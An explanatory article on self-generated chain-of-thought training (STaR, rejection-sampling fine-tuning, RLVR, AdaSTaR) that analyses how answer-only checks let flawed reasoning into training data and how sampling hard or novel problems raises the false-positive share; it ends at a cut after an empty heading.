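# Diversity versus quality in self-generated training data: why sampling hard or novel problems can degrade chain-of-thought reasoning

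## How a model trains on its own reasoning

A large language model usually writes out its steps before it answers a mathematics problem. This written reasoning is called a trace, though papers also call it a rationale, chain of thought or rollout. Training on good traces improves a model's reasoning. Such traces are slow and expensive for people to write, but problems with only a final answer are plentiful, so since 2022 developers have had models generate their own traces. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks its final answers, and the model trains on the traces whose answers are correct. Repeating this process creates a self-training loop.

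The program in the middle of the training loop checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. This takes little compute, but it can accept a trace that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. That risk matters when deciding how widely to sample. Harder problems, unfamiliar problems and more attempts at each problem can all teach the model things it can't learn from easy successes alone, but they can also let more bad reasoning into the training data.

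### One round of the loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, whose approach later methods followed. It needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples.

1. The worked examples go in front of each question, so that the model imitates their format, and the model writes a trace and an answer. STaR uses greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next word, so each question gets a single attempt.
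2. The answer check discards every trace whose final answer is wrong.
3. The original pretrained model trains on the surviving questions, traces and answers, as if a teacher had written them.
4. The newly trained model writes the traces for the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

The filter relies on the assumption, which Zelikman and colleagues state openly, that traces that lead to correct answers are of better quality than traces that do not. This is plausible on average, but it does not guarantee the quality of any single trace.

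They also connect the loop to reinforcement learning, the family of methods that adjust a model so as to raise a reward. Suppose the goal is to maximize the expected number of right answers. For a question x with known answer y, a sampled trace r and a sampled answer ŷ, the direction in which to move the model's parameters is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

where the sum runs over the questions. The second factor points towards making that trace and answer more probable. The first is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so throwing away the failures amounts to multiplying by zero. The trace r appears in the second factor and not in the first. Training thus makes the whole of the reasoning more likely, on the strength of a test that looks at the last line.

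Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses many attempts at each question instead of one. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first train a model on human-written solutions, then sample up to 100 traces per question from it at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word; at zero the model always picks the most likely one.) They drop traces with a wrong final answer or with calculations that don't match when Python recomputes them. They then keep one trace for each distinct list of equations, add these to the human-written solutions, and train the pretrained model on the combined set. They do this only once. Later authors often use the names of this method and the single-attempt method interchangeably, and the details vary considerably between developers. The textbook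 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists rejection sampling among the most widely used and least documented methods in its field.

### Problems the model cannot solve

A problem that the model never gets right contributes no traces, so the model learns nothing from it and the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues address this with rationalization. For each failed problem, they add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a trace that leads to it. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with the option "grocery cart" marked as correct. If the new trace ends in the right answer, they remove the hint from the prompt and add the example to the training set. The model then trains on a question followed by reasoning that appears to have reached the answer without help.

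Ordinary sampling draws reasoning traces from p(r | x), the model's distribution given the question, while rationalization draws them from p(r | x, y), its distribution given the question and the answer. Rationalization produces right answers far more often, but the model can pass the correctness check by repeating the answer from the prompt, even if its reasoning is flawed. The check therefore filters out little. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left rationalization out of their version of the loop because it introduced flawed traces, and sampled many attempts per problem instead.

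If the model still fails when given the answer as a hint, the problem drops out of that round's training set, so this kind of loop favours easy problems unless it is designed not to. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) therefore interpret STaR as a biased statistical procedure that gives too little weight to difficult examples when rationalization fails.

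### Restarting or continuing

After each round, the developer chooses which model to train next. Zelikman and colleagues always restart from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting, which means learning the particular training examples too closely. Singh and colleagues do the same to limit how far the model drifts from its general abilities. Other developers continue from the model the previous round produced. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) calls restarting "resetting" and continuing "accumulating".

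Whether each round resets the model's parameters or keeps training them affects how long a bad trace can do harm. With resetting, a flawed trace from round two can affect round four only through the traces that later models write, and those traces have to pass the check again. If training accumulates, the flawed trace's effect on the parameters also carries over. Even with resetting, a bad habit that reliably produces right answers will pass the check in every round.

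### The same check as a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards each trace according to whether its answer passes a check, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how a family of open models was trained, introduced the name and presents the method as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping approaches such as STaR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models. One common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of traces for one problem and scores each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO also pushes the model away from rejected traces, whereas rejection sampling learns only from accepted ones.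 If every trace in a group passes, or every trace fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In a group of four, a single success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58; if three traces pass, each success scores only +0.58. A lone success on a hard problem therefore influences training three times as strongly as each of three successes on an easier one, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

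Developers still use the older loop, often in combination with RLVR. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) applies rejection-sampling fine-tuning to a weather-reporting model, either alone or to prepare for reinforcement learning. It keeps at most two accepted traces per question, which stops easy questions from filling the training set. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning and restarts from the clean pretrained model. It also adds a second filter, in which another language model grades the reasoning itself.

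### Right answer, wrong reasoning

Suppose a model is asked how much 2 tickets cost at 2 dollars each. It writes that the problem contains the numbers 2 and 2, that adding the numbers gives the total, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer is right, but the method is wrong, since it would give 8 instead of 15 for 3 tickets at 5 dollars each. An answer check accepts the trace, and so would the Python test of Yuan and colleagues, because the arithmetic is correct. Training on the trace pushes a model slightly towards adding whatever numbers appear in a problem.

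A reasoning trace is a false positive when its final answer is right but its reasoning is flawed. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a flawed positive and formally defines it as a trace whose answer matches the known one but which has at least one logically invalid step. Typical cases are guesses and traces that skip a crucial step. Zelikman and colleagues describe circular traces on multiple-choice questions, which state that the answer must have some property, assert that one option has it, and conclude without giving a reason. Taken literally, the formal definition also covers a trace that contains an error and then corrects it, so any count of false positives depends partly on how strictly someone applies the definition.

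Two quantities describe how bad the problem is. Suppose that 60 of 100 traces are sound and 40 are flawed. All the sound traces and 4 of the flawed ones pass the check.

- The slip-through probability, written ε, is the chance that a flawed trace passes: 4 out of 40, or 10%.
- The false-positive share is the fraction of accepted traces that are flawed: 4 out of 64, or about 6%.

The probability ε that an unsound trace passes the answer check depends heavily on the form of the question. A blind guess passes one time in five when there are five answer options, but almost never when the question asks for an open numerical answer. The share of accepted traces that are false positives depends on both ε and how many sound traces the model produces, so it can rise on harder problems even if ε stays the same.

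Papers use "false positive rate" for both quantities. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) use it for the share of accepted solutions with wrong reasoning. Gupta and Joshi use it for ε, the chance that the check accepts a response that deserves rejection. They note that what deserves rejection is a choice. Most work on faulty checkers is about wrong final answers, and a right answer with bad steps counts as an error only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the phrase first for ε and then, within a few paragraphs, for the share. A "false positive rate of 10%" could therefore mean 10% of accepted solutions or 10% of the responses that deserve rejection.

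### Four kinds of diversity, and novelty

A problem's pass rate is the fraction of the model's attempts at it that pass the check. In the ticket example above, the pass rate was 64%, even though only 60% of the traces were sound. A problem is hard if its pass rate is low for the model being trained, so the same problem can be hard in the first round and easy by the fifth.

"Diversity" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a training set can be highly diverse in one sense and not at all in another. Suppose five problems, in order of difficulty for some model, are (A) 17 × 6, (B) the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, (C) 15% of 80, (D) when two trains meet, and (E) the number of ways to make 50 cents from coins. In earlier rounds the model trained only on A, B and C. The developer can now use ten training examples and is considering five ways to choose them. Each example must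 be an accepted trace, and repeats are allowed.

- Broad: six examples for A (two wordings of one method, three copies of each) and one for each other problem.
- Even: three for A, three for B, two for C and two for D, with a single trace per problem repeated.
- Reworded: five for A and five for B, all ten worded differently, with one method per problem.
- Many methods: four for A and four for B, each with three traces by three methods and one repeat, plus two wordings of one method for C.
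- New: ten copies of one trace for E.

| Training set | Coverage | Problem diversity | Solution diversity | Approach diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100% | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Even | 80% | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Reworded | 40% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Many methods | 60% | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0% |
| New | 20% | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

A different row scores best in each column. Coverage is the fraction of problems with at least one accepted trace. It is closely related to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a problem with a pass rate of 10% has a 65% chance of entering the training set after ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Problem diversity is how evenly training covers the available problems, measured here as the chance that two examples drawn at random, with replacement, concern different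 problems. Broad covers all five problems but still uses most of its budget on the easiest. AdaSTaR, a variant of STaR, is designed to correct this kind of imbalance.

Solution diversity is the number of distinct accepted traces per problem, averaged here over all five problems. This number depends on which traces count as distinct. Yuan and colleagues compare lists of equations, so they treat 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. Approach diversity counts only differences in strategy, which *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates from wording, notation and exposition. For example, splitting 17 × 6 into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 is one approach, and subtracting 3 × 6 from 20 × 6 is another. A program cannot easily tell approaches apart, so researchers tend to use a second language model to compare them. In *ROAM-GRPO* (2026), that model disregards voice, syntax and verbosity and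 scores two solutions from 0 (entirely distinct) to 100 (entirely equivalent). Approach diversity is also hard to produce on demand. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) observes that raising the temperature changes the words without necessarily changing the method.

Novelty is how much an example differs from what the model has already trained on, measured here by the share of examples about D or E. A set can consist entirely of novel examples and have almost no diversity, as New does. A problem can also be novel without being difficult, as 17 × 7 would be for this model.

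The figures in the table would be the same if half the traces were false positives, meaning flawed traces that pass the check. Each one counts towards coverage like any other trace and adds a distinct solution. If its error is unusual enough, a judge may also credit it as a new approach.

Zelikman and colleagues raised this concern at the start of the method, warning that sampling more, at higher temperatures, makes right answers with wrong reasoning more likely. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, describe a more general tradeoff that often arises between quality and diversity in training data. They also note that the usual quality score for mathematics checks only whether the final answer matches the known one, not the intermediate steps. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics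 for Text*, try to measure quality and diversity separately, with one number for how closely a dataset resembles a reference text and another for how much of the reference it covers. Close resemblance does not guarantee sound reasoning, since a fluent solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps can look very much like a correct one.

Suppose a narrow sample yields 100 accepted traces, 5 of them flawed, and a wider sample yields 150, 20 of them flawed. The data is worse by false-positive share, which rises from 5% to 13%. But the wider sample also has 35 more sound traces, perhaps on problems the model could not solve before. Which sample is better for training depends on whether the model gains more from those 35 traces than it loses from the 15 additional flawed ones.

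## AdaSTaR: sampling neglected and hard problems first

A self-training loop that attempts every problem equally often can still train on some problems far more than others, because only solved problems reach the training set. Over ten rounds with one attempt per round, a problem with a 90% pass rate supplies about nine traces, while one with a 15% pass rate supplies one or two.

Koh and colleagues found a gap of about this size when they ran STaR on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After ten rounds, the model had trained on each hard question once or twice and on each easy one 10 to 13 times. The average was about six times per question, judging by the 1,418 training questions and the batch size, which started at 320 traces and grew by 20% a round.

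The gap in training frequency also lasts. Koh and colleagues sorted the problems in six datasets into quarters by how often the model had trained on them, then checked again three rounds later. On average, 72.4% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still there, as were 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter. If problems moved between quarters at random, both figures would be 25%.

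Singh and colleagues had already noticed this imbalance. Their version of the loop, ReST-EM, makes 32 attempts at each problem and keeps at most ten accepted traces. Koh and colleagues tested it with 11 attempts and a cap of three, because larger values used much more compute and did worse. If an easy problem yields eight accepted traces and a hard one yields two, a cap of three reduces the ratio from 4:1 to 1.5:1. But the cap adds no hard traces, and the model has already used compute to generate the easy ones it removes. ReST-EM averaged 68.7% accuracy over the six datasets, compared with 67.5% for STaR. The cap may not be the cause of this small gain, since ReST-EM also makes more attempts per problem and uses no hints.

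### The diversity rule

AdaSTaR changes which problems the model attempts in the first place. It keeps two numbers for each problem i: t̃ᵢ, the last round in which the model attempted the problem, and wᵢ, the fraction of the attempts in that round that passed. Problem i goes ahead of problem j in the queue if

t̃ᵢ < t̃ⱼ, or t̃ᵢ = t̃ⱼ and wᵢ < wⱼ.

The problem that has gone longest without being sampled goes first, and ties go to the problem with the lower pass rate. Suppose four problems have the following records just before round six.

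| Place in queue | Last attempted | Pass rate in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 2 | 100% |
| 2 | Round 4 | 0% |
| 3 | Round 4 | 50% |
| 4 | Round 5 | 0% |

The easiest problem comes first because the model has gone longest without trying it. The final problem is as hard as any of the others, but it comes last because the model tried it in the previous round. Difficulty decides only the order of the second and third problems.

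The model works down this queue until enough traces have passed the answer check to fill the batch, and then it trains. Standard STaR attempts the whole dataset every round and discards any accepted traces that don't fit in the batch, so stopping early saves a good deal of compute whatever the order of the queue.

AdaSTaR orders its queue by when the model last attempted each problem rather than when it last trained on that problem. Ordering by training date would keep problems the model cannot solve at the front, where they would use up attempts in every round.

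The pass rates require no extra sampling, because the loop makes these attempts anyway. But they are rough, because most of the methods in the comparison, including AdaSTaR, make only two attempts per problem, so the recorded rate can only be 0, ½ or 1. A problem with a true pass rate of 50% fails two independent attempts a quarter of the time, and then gets the same recorded rate of 0 as an impossible problem.

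The queue also leaves the answer check in place, so even when the model attempts hard and easy problems equally often, the hard ones produce fewer accepted traces. The imbalance therefore shrinks but doesn't disappear. Koh and colleagues measure this imbalance by the standard deviation of the number of times the model trains on each problem. The diversity rule lowers it from 1.72 to 1.44, averaged over the six datasets.

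That measure appears to leave out problems the model never trains on. On GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems, the standard deviation under the diversity rule is 0.00 over the first two rounds. Two batches hold only 704 traces, so the model can't have trained on every problem equally often. It must have trained once on each problem it reached, and the calculation must have ignored the rest. The standard deviation therefore measures how evenly training is spread over the problems the model trained on, and doesn't measure how much of the full set they cover.

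### Auditing the accepted traces

Koh and colleagues suspected that adding harder problems to the data would bring in more false positives, so they compared the diversity rule with STaR-Acc, a version of STaR that accumulates training from round to round. AdaSTaR is built on STaR-Acc, so the two runs differ mainly in problem selection. The researchers drew 100 accepted traces at random from each method, all from the same round of training. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, then read each question, trace and answer, and listed the traces whose reasoning did not support the answer.

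In one of the paper's example questions, a block has 6 houses, a mailman has 24 pieces of junk mail for each block, and the model must work out how many pieces each house should get. The model trained with STaR-Acc wrote that there are 6 houses and 24 pieces per block, so each house gets 24 / 6 = 4. The model trained with the diversity rule wrote that there are 6 blocks with 24 pieces each, then that there are 24 pieces for 6 blocks, and finally that each house gets 24 / 6 = 4.

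The second trace mistakes houses for blocks. It also contradicts itself, since six blocks with 24 pieces each would need 144 pieces. The answer is still right because the trace uses the misread 6 in the same division that a correct reading would. The mistake would matter if the question asked how much mail the mailman needs for six blocks.

Across four datasets, the diversity rule led to an average "9% increase in false positives". Koh and colleagues plot the percentage of accepted traces that are flawed, so percentage points are the more natural reading, but their wording could also mean a relative increase. If 20% of STaR-Acc's accepted traces were flawed (a made-up figure), the share would rise to 29% under the first reading and to 21.8% under the second.

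With shares of 20% and 29%, and 100 traces per method on each of the four datasets, the standard error of the average difference is about 3 percentage points. A nine-point rise would then be hard to attribute to chance, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. If each method had only 100 traces across all four datasets, the standard error would be about 6 points and the evidence for a rise would be weak. A relative rise of 9% would be too small to distinguish from chance in either case.

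The same judge scored both methods, so missing a constant fraction of flaws would shrink the measured gap without reversing it. However, model judges do miss many flaws, and nobody has checked this judge against human readers on these traces. Flaws may also be harder to spot in traces for harder problems, in which case the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

The gap could have two explanations, because the audit matched the two methods by training round and not by problem. The diversity rule could raise the false-positive share because it samples more hard problems, on which any model would write more flawed traces. Or training on those traces could have made the model reason worse on every problem. Only the second would mean that training damaged the model. Testing both models on the same fixed list of problems would distinguish these explanations.

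### The curriculum rule

Koh and colleagues responded with a second rule, which limits the first while the model is weak. They measure the model's strength by its training accuracy in the current round, α, which ranges from 0 to 1. Of the m problems the model attempted in the round, AdaSTaR updates the records of only the first mα² (rounded down), counting from the front of the queue. Those problems get a new date and a new pass rate, and the new date sends them to the back. The others keep their old records, so they stay near the front.

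Suppose a round attempts 100 problems that all have the same previous date, so they are ordered from hardest to easiest. At α = 0.5, the rule updates 100 × 0.5² = 25 records. The 25 hardest problems go to the back of the queue, and the 75 easier ones come up again next round. At α = 0.9, it updates 100 × 0.9² = 81 records, and only the 19 easiest problems come up again. A weak model therefore works briefly on the hardest problems before returning to the easier ones, and this effect fades as accuracy rises. Koh and colleagues chose to square α but did not tune this choice in detail. Squaring makes the effect fade faster, since without it the rule would update 50 and 90 records.

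The rule never selects easy problems directly, and it also changes how often problems repeat. If each round attempts about the same number of problems, then at α = 0.5 only a quarter of them are replaced each time. A typical problem therefore stays in the sample for about four rounds in a row, compared with little more than one at α = 0.9. So a weak model gets easier problems again, but it also repeats more of them from round to round. Any benefit from the curriculum could come from the easier problems or from the repetition.

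### Accuracy with each rule

Koh and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2025 that the complete AdaSTaR method had the best test accuracy on all six datasets, though it tied with three other methods on GSM8K. It used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate competitor. The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for every dataset except GSM8K, where they switched to Qwen 2.5 3B because no version of the loop improved Llama.

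Koh and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. This ablation is the important comparison for judging the effect of diversity on its own. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Hints" refers to rationalization.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Hints | STaR-Acc | Diversity rule alone | Both rules (AdaSTaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder (cause and effect) | 2 | on | 94.2 | 52.4 | 95.6 |
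| ANLI (whether one text implies another) | 3 | on | 64.8 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | usually 4 | on | 73.2 | 72.0 | 73.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | on | 74.6 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | any number | off | 77.0 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | any number | off | 71.5 | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| Average of all six | | | 75.9 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| Average without CLadder | | | 72.2 | 71.5 | 74.2 |

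Average accuracy falls sharply, from 75.9 to 68.3, as Koh and colleagues say, but CLadder accounts for 92% of the decline. Without CLadder, the average falls by 0.7 points, and on ANLI the diversity rule alone improves accuracy by a point.

These remaining differences are too small to interpret. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.2 on five of the datasets and a multiple of 0.5 on SVAMP, as one would expect from test samples of 500 and 200 questions. The standard error is about 2 points for a score of 73% on 500 questions, and about 3 points for a score of 72% on 200. No change outside CLadder is as large as 2 points. Koh and colleagues also used one random seed throughout, so their results don't show how much accuracy varies between runs of the same method. They report each run's best round, and because they added ARC-Challenge's validation questions to the training data, they seem to have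 picked the best round on at least that dataset using the test questions, which inflates every method's accuracy somewhat.

### What happened on CLadder

CLadder's questions take a yes-or-no answer, so guessing scores about 50%. The model trained with the diversity rule alone scored 52.4% in its best round, which on 500 test questions is within about one standard error of guessing. It seems never to have learned the task. The audit points to a different kind of failure, in which flawed training data degrades a model's reasoning. Such a model should first learn something and then lose it, or settle at a lower level.

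Other methods also stayed near chance on CLadder. STaR and ReST-EM both scored 53.4%, and two others scored 53.8% and 52.8%. AdaSTaR and STaR-Acc, a variant of STaR that trains on every accepted trace, both scored above 94%. Few runs ended in between. Training on CLadder seems either to raise accuracy sharply or to leave it at chance, and a small early improvement might decide which. With one seed per method, it is impossible to tell whether the diversity rule reliably prevents the sharp rise or the run testing it was unlucky. Other comparisons in the study also depend heavily on CLadder. For example, it accounts for about four-fifths of STaR-Acc's 8.4-point average lead over STaR.

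Even so, false positives might do the most harm on CLadder, because half of all blind guesses on a yes-or-no question pass the answer check. A model that starts training at chance level gets about as many right answers from worthless reasoning as it would from coin flips, so it has to learn from a slight surplus of sound traces. Sampling the hardest problems first could shrink that surplus until nothing is left to learn from. On this account, the slip-through probability is the main cause of the damage, and CLadder is where the damage should appear.

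But then the damage should also shrink steadily as guessing gets harder, from ANLI with three possible answers to the mathematics problems. The table doesn't show this pattern. ANLI's answers are the second easiest to guess, yet it is the only dataset where the diversity rule helped on its own. The losses on the two mathematics datasets, where guessing almost never works, are slightly larger than those on the multiple-choice science and common-sense questions. All of these changes are within the noise, so they don't refute the account, but they don't support it outside CLadder either.

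GSM8K can't test the effect of sampling hard problems first. The model attempted only a fraction of the 7,473 problems in the first two rounds, and all the problems it had yet to attempt had the same blank record, so the queue couldn't rank them by difficulty. In those rounds it was simply putting new problems first, and AdaSTaR reached its best accuracy on this dataset in the second round.

### Does sampling hard problems help or hurt?

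Two more variants in the ablation separate the effect of difficulty from that of neglect. In the first, Koh and colleagues kept the curriculum but dropped the pass rate from the queue, leaving only waiting time. Average accuracy was 75.9%, the same as STaR-Acc, and restoring the pass rate raised it to 77.8%. Without CLadder, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 74.2%, so the gain doesn't depend on that one dataset. If the gain holds up, moving hard problems forward improved the model as long as the curriculum was also in place.

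The second variant reversed the priorities, sampling problems with the lowest pass rate first and using waiting time to break ties. It then sampled the same difficult problems round after round. Training became as uneven as under STaR-Acc, with a standard deviation of 1.73, and average accuracy fell to 71.4%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the likely cause was poorer reasoning in the accepted traces. Once again, most of the fall is on CLadder, where this variant scored 67.8%. Without CLadder, it averages 72.1%, level with STaR-Acc.

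The tested combinations don't include a queue ordered by waiting time alone, with no curriculum. Testing one would show whether the collapse on CLadder came from attempting hard problems early or just from working through the dataset in turn. STaR-Acc is not a substitute for this test because it attempts the whole dataset every round.

The case for the curriculum is stronger than the case against diversity. AdaSTaR beats the diversity rule alone on every dataset, by an average of 2.7 points excluding CLadder. The reason for this gain is less certain. Koh and colleagues say that the curriculum keeps accuracy up while leaving training just as diverse. The average standard deviations of 1.44 and 1.45 seem to support this, but SVAMP dominates those averages because its standard deviations are about four times as large as those of the other datasets. On the five datasets other than SVAMP, the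 average is 1.10 for STaR-Acc, 0.81 for the diversity rule alone and 0.95 for AdaSTaR. The curriculum therefore undoes nearly half of the diversity rule's gain in evenness on those datasets, which is consistent with the curriculum's tendency to repeat problems.

Koh and colleagues also audited only STaR-Acc and the diversity rule, so they did not report a false-positive share for AdaSTaR itself. In their explanation, hard problems produce flawed traces, which lower accuracy, and the curriculum interrupts the first step. The audit covers the link between hard problems and flawed traces, but they assume that the curriculum reduces the number of flawed traces. The curriculum might instead work by repetition, or by keeping early training on problems where the model has something to learn, without changing the false-positive share much.

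Koh and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 7B. AdaSTaR matched or beat the other self-training methods in four of the five additional pairings of model and dataset. Compared with STaR-Acc, its results ranged from 0.5 points worse to 3.2 points better. These runs support the complete method, but none tested the diversity rule alone, so the evidence that the rule does harm still comes from the six results in the table.

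### Hints as a rival explanation

On the four non-mathematics datasets, the model got hints after failed attempts. Hints give hard problems another way into the training data, and this way is the most likely to let in bad reasoning.

Suppose hinted attempts pass 90% of the time. An easy problem with a first-attempt pass rate of 80% enters the training set without a hint 80% of the time and with a hint 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so hints produce about 18% of its accepted traces. A hard problem with a first-attempt pass rate of 20% enters without a hint 20% of the time and with one 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, so hints produce about 78% of its accepted traces. Sampling more hard problems would therefore raise the share of hinted traces in the training set, even if the model's unaided reasoning on those problems were sound.

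If this is what happened, the audit measured the harm from hints as much as the harm from difficulty, and a loop without hints might sample hard problems more safely. Koh and colleagues turned hints off for mathematics because they made performance meaningfully worse. But the junk-mail trace comes from a mathematics problem, where the model had no hint to work back from, so hints can't be the full explanation.

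The accuracy figures don't show whether hints did the harm. The diversity rule alone lost about 1.5 points on each of the mathematics datasets, where hints were off, and an average of 0.1 points on the three datasets with hints other than CLadder. If hints did the harm, one would expect the reverse, though again the differences are within the noise. CLadder had hints on, and at a first-attempt pass rate of 50%, nearly half of its accepted traces would have come from them. But STaR-Acc also used hints on CLadder and reached 94.2%.

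A direct test would be to run the diversity rule on CLadder without hints, over several seeds. It would be easier to mark which of the audited traces came from a hinted attempt and compare the false-positive share in the rest.

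## More attempts per problem: why rare correct answers are more often flawed

A developer can also bring more hard problems into the training data by letting the model attempt every problem more times. Rao and colleagues argue that the traces gained this way are more likely to be false positives. Their short probability argument applies to any loop whose answer check sometimes accepts flawed reasoning.

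### The false-positive share on a single problem

Let α be the chance that one attempt at a problem produces a sound trace. (In AdaSTaR's curriculum rule, the same letter stood for training accuracy.) Rao and colleagues assume that the answer check accepts every sound trace, and that it accepts flawed traces with a fixed slip-through probability ε. Of all attempts, a fraction α are then sound and pass, and a fraction (1 − α)ε are flawed and pass. The false-positive share is the flawed passes divided by all passes:

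(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

| Chance of a sound trace (α) | Share at ε = 0.05 | Share at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 96% |

An ε of 0.25 corresponds to blind guessing on a question with four options. The check is equally strict throughout each column. The flawed share of accepted traces rises because sound traces become rare while flawed ones keep passing at the same rate. Similarly, when a disease is rare, most positive screening results can be false alarms even if the test is good.

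On any one problem, a trace that passes after 15 failures is as likely to be sound as one that passes on the first attempt, because the formula does not include the number of attempts. Extra attempts change the training data by changing which problems get into it.

### How extra attempts change the mixture

Suppose a model faces 50 easy problems with α = 0.8 and 50 hard ones with α = 0.02. The slip-through probability is 0.05 for all of them, and the developer keeps one accepted trace per problem. An attempt passes 81% of the time on an easy problem and 6.9% of the time on a hard one, which gives these expected numbers:

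| Attempts per problem | Accepted traces | Sound | Flawed | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 41 | 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 62 | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| 16 | 84 | 59 | 25 | 30% |

Among hard problems, 71% of accepted traces are flawed whether each problem gets one attempt or 16. The overall share of flawed traces rises with more attempts only because hard problems then make up more of the data.

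Going from 1 to 16 attempts adds about 18 sound traces and 22 flawed ones. Attempts 2 through 4 add about twice as many sound traces as flawed ones, mostly because the model solves easy problems it happened to miss before. After that, almost all the new traces come from hard problems, and more than twice as many are flawed as sound.

The result also depends on how many accepted traces the developer keeps per problem. If the developer kept them all, easy problems would supply about 12 times as many traces as hard ones at any number of attempts, and the false-positive share would stay at 7%. Capping the number kept per problem makes the mix of easy and hard problems more even, which raises the false-positive share.

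In practice nobody knows α for a given problem, only how often the model has passed. In the fuller version of their argument, Rao and colleagues treat every value of α from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and then update on the results. If the model passes once in N attempts, the expected false-positive share works out at

εN / (1 + εN)

With ε = 0.05, this is 9% for one pass in 2 attempts, 29% for one in 8 and 44% for one in 16. The figure rises because failures are evidence that the problem is hard for this model, and a larger share of passes on hard problems is flawed. The failures themselves do not make the accepted trace worse.

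### Human and model judges

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on traces from Qwen3-8B, an open model. The model wrote up to eight traces per problem, and the researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it needed to produce both a pass and a failure. In the two later groups, the early attempts had all failed. Three raters with mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted traces from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group. The table gives the percentage that each judge found flawed.

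| Attempts needed | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| 3–4 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| 5–8 | 49.0 | 24.4 | 12.6 |

The human-graded figures have standard errors of 4 to 5 points. The rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the step from 28% to 35% could easily be noise. Only one person graded each trace, so we don't know how often raters would have disagreed.

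Both models found the same trend as the human raters but far fewer flaws. Qwen2.5-72B flagged about a quarter as many traces as the humans in every group, and the DeepSeek model flagged about half as many. The prompt told the models to fail any solution with an unjustified jump, so lenient instructions can't explain the gap. Missing flaws also made the measured rise smaller. It was 21 points for the human raters, about 13 for the DeepSeek model and about 6 for Qwen. AdaSTaR's audit relied on GPT-4o, so it could underestimate the increase for the same reason.

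GPT-4o has this weakness. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared it and two open models with human annotators on 453 solutions. They measured how many of the solutions each model flagged were actually flawed, and how many of the flawed solutions it caught. None of the models did well, but all three are now old. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 independently graded 239 traces with right answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They agreed on 228, though two judges can agree because they overlook the same flaws.

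The human figures are high for an answer check on mathematics, but not unusual. Ding and colleagues, whose method detects and penalizes flawed traces, found that 20–40% of correct answers from various models had flawed reasoning.

A single value of ε fits the human ratings fairly well. With ε = 0.17, the formula for one pass in N attempts gives 25% for the first group, 34–40% for the second and 46–58% for the third. Three data points are a weak test of a model with one adjustable number. Still, 0.17 is far higher than blind guessing could achieve on questions with open numerical answers, so most of the flawed traces that passed were probably largely correct solutions with a gap or an error that happened not to change the answer, rather than guesses.

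### Earlier measurements

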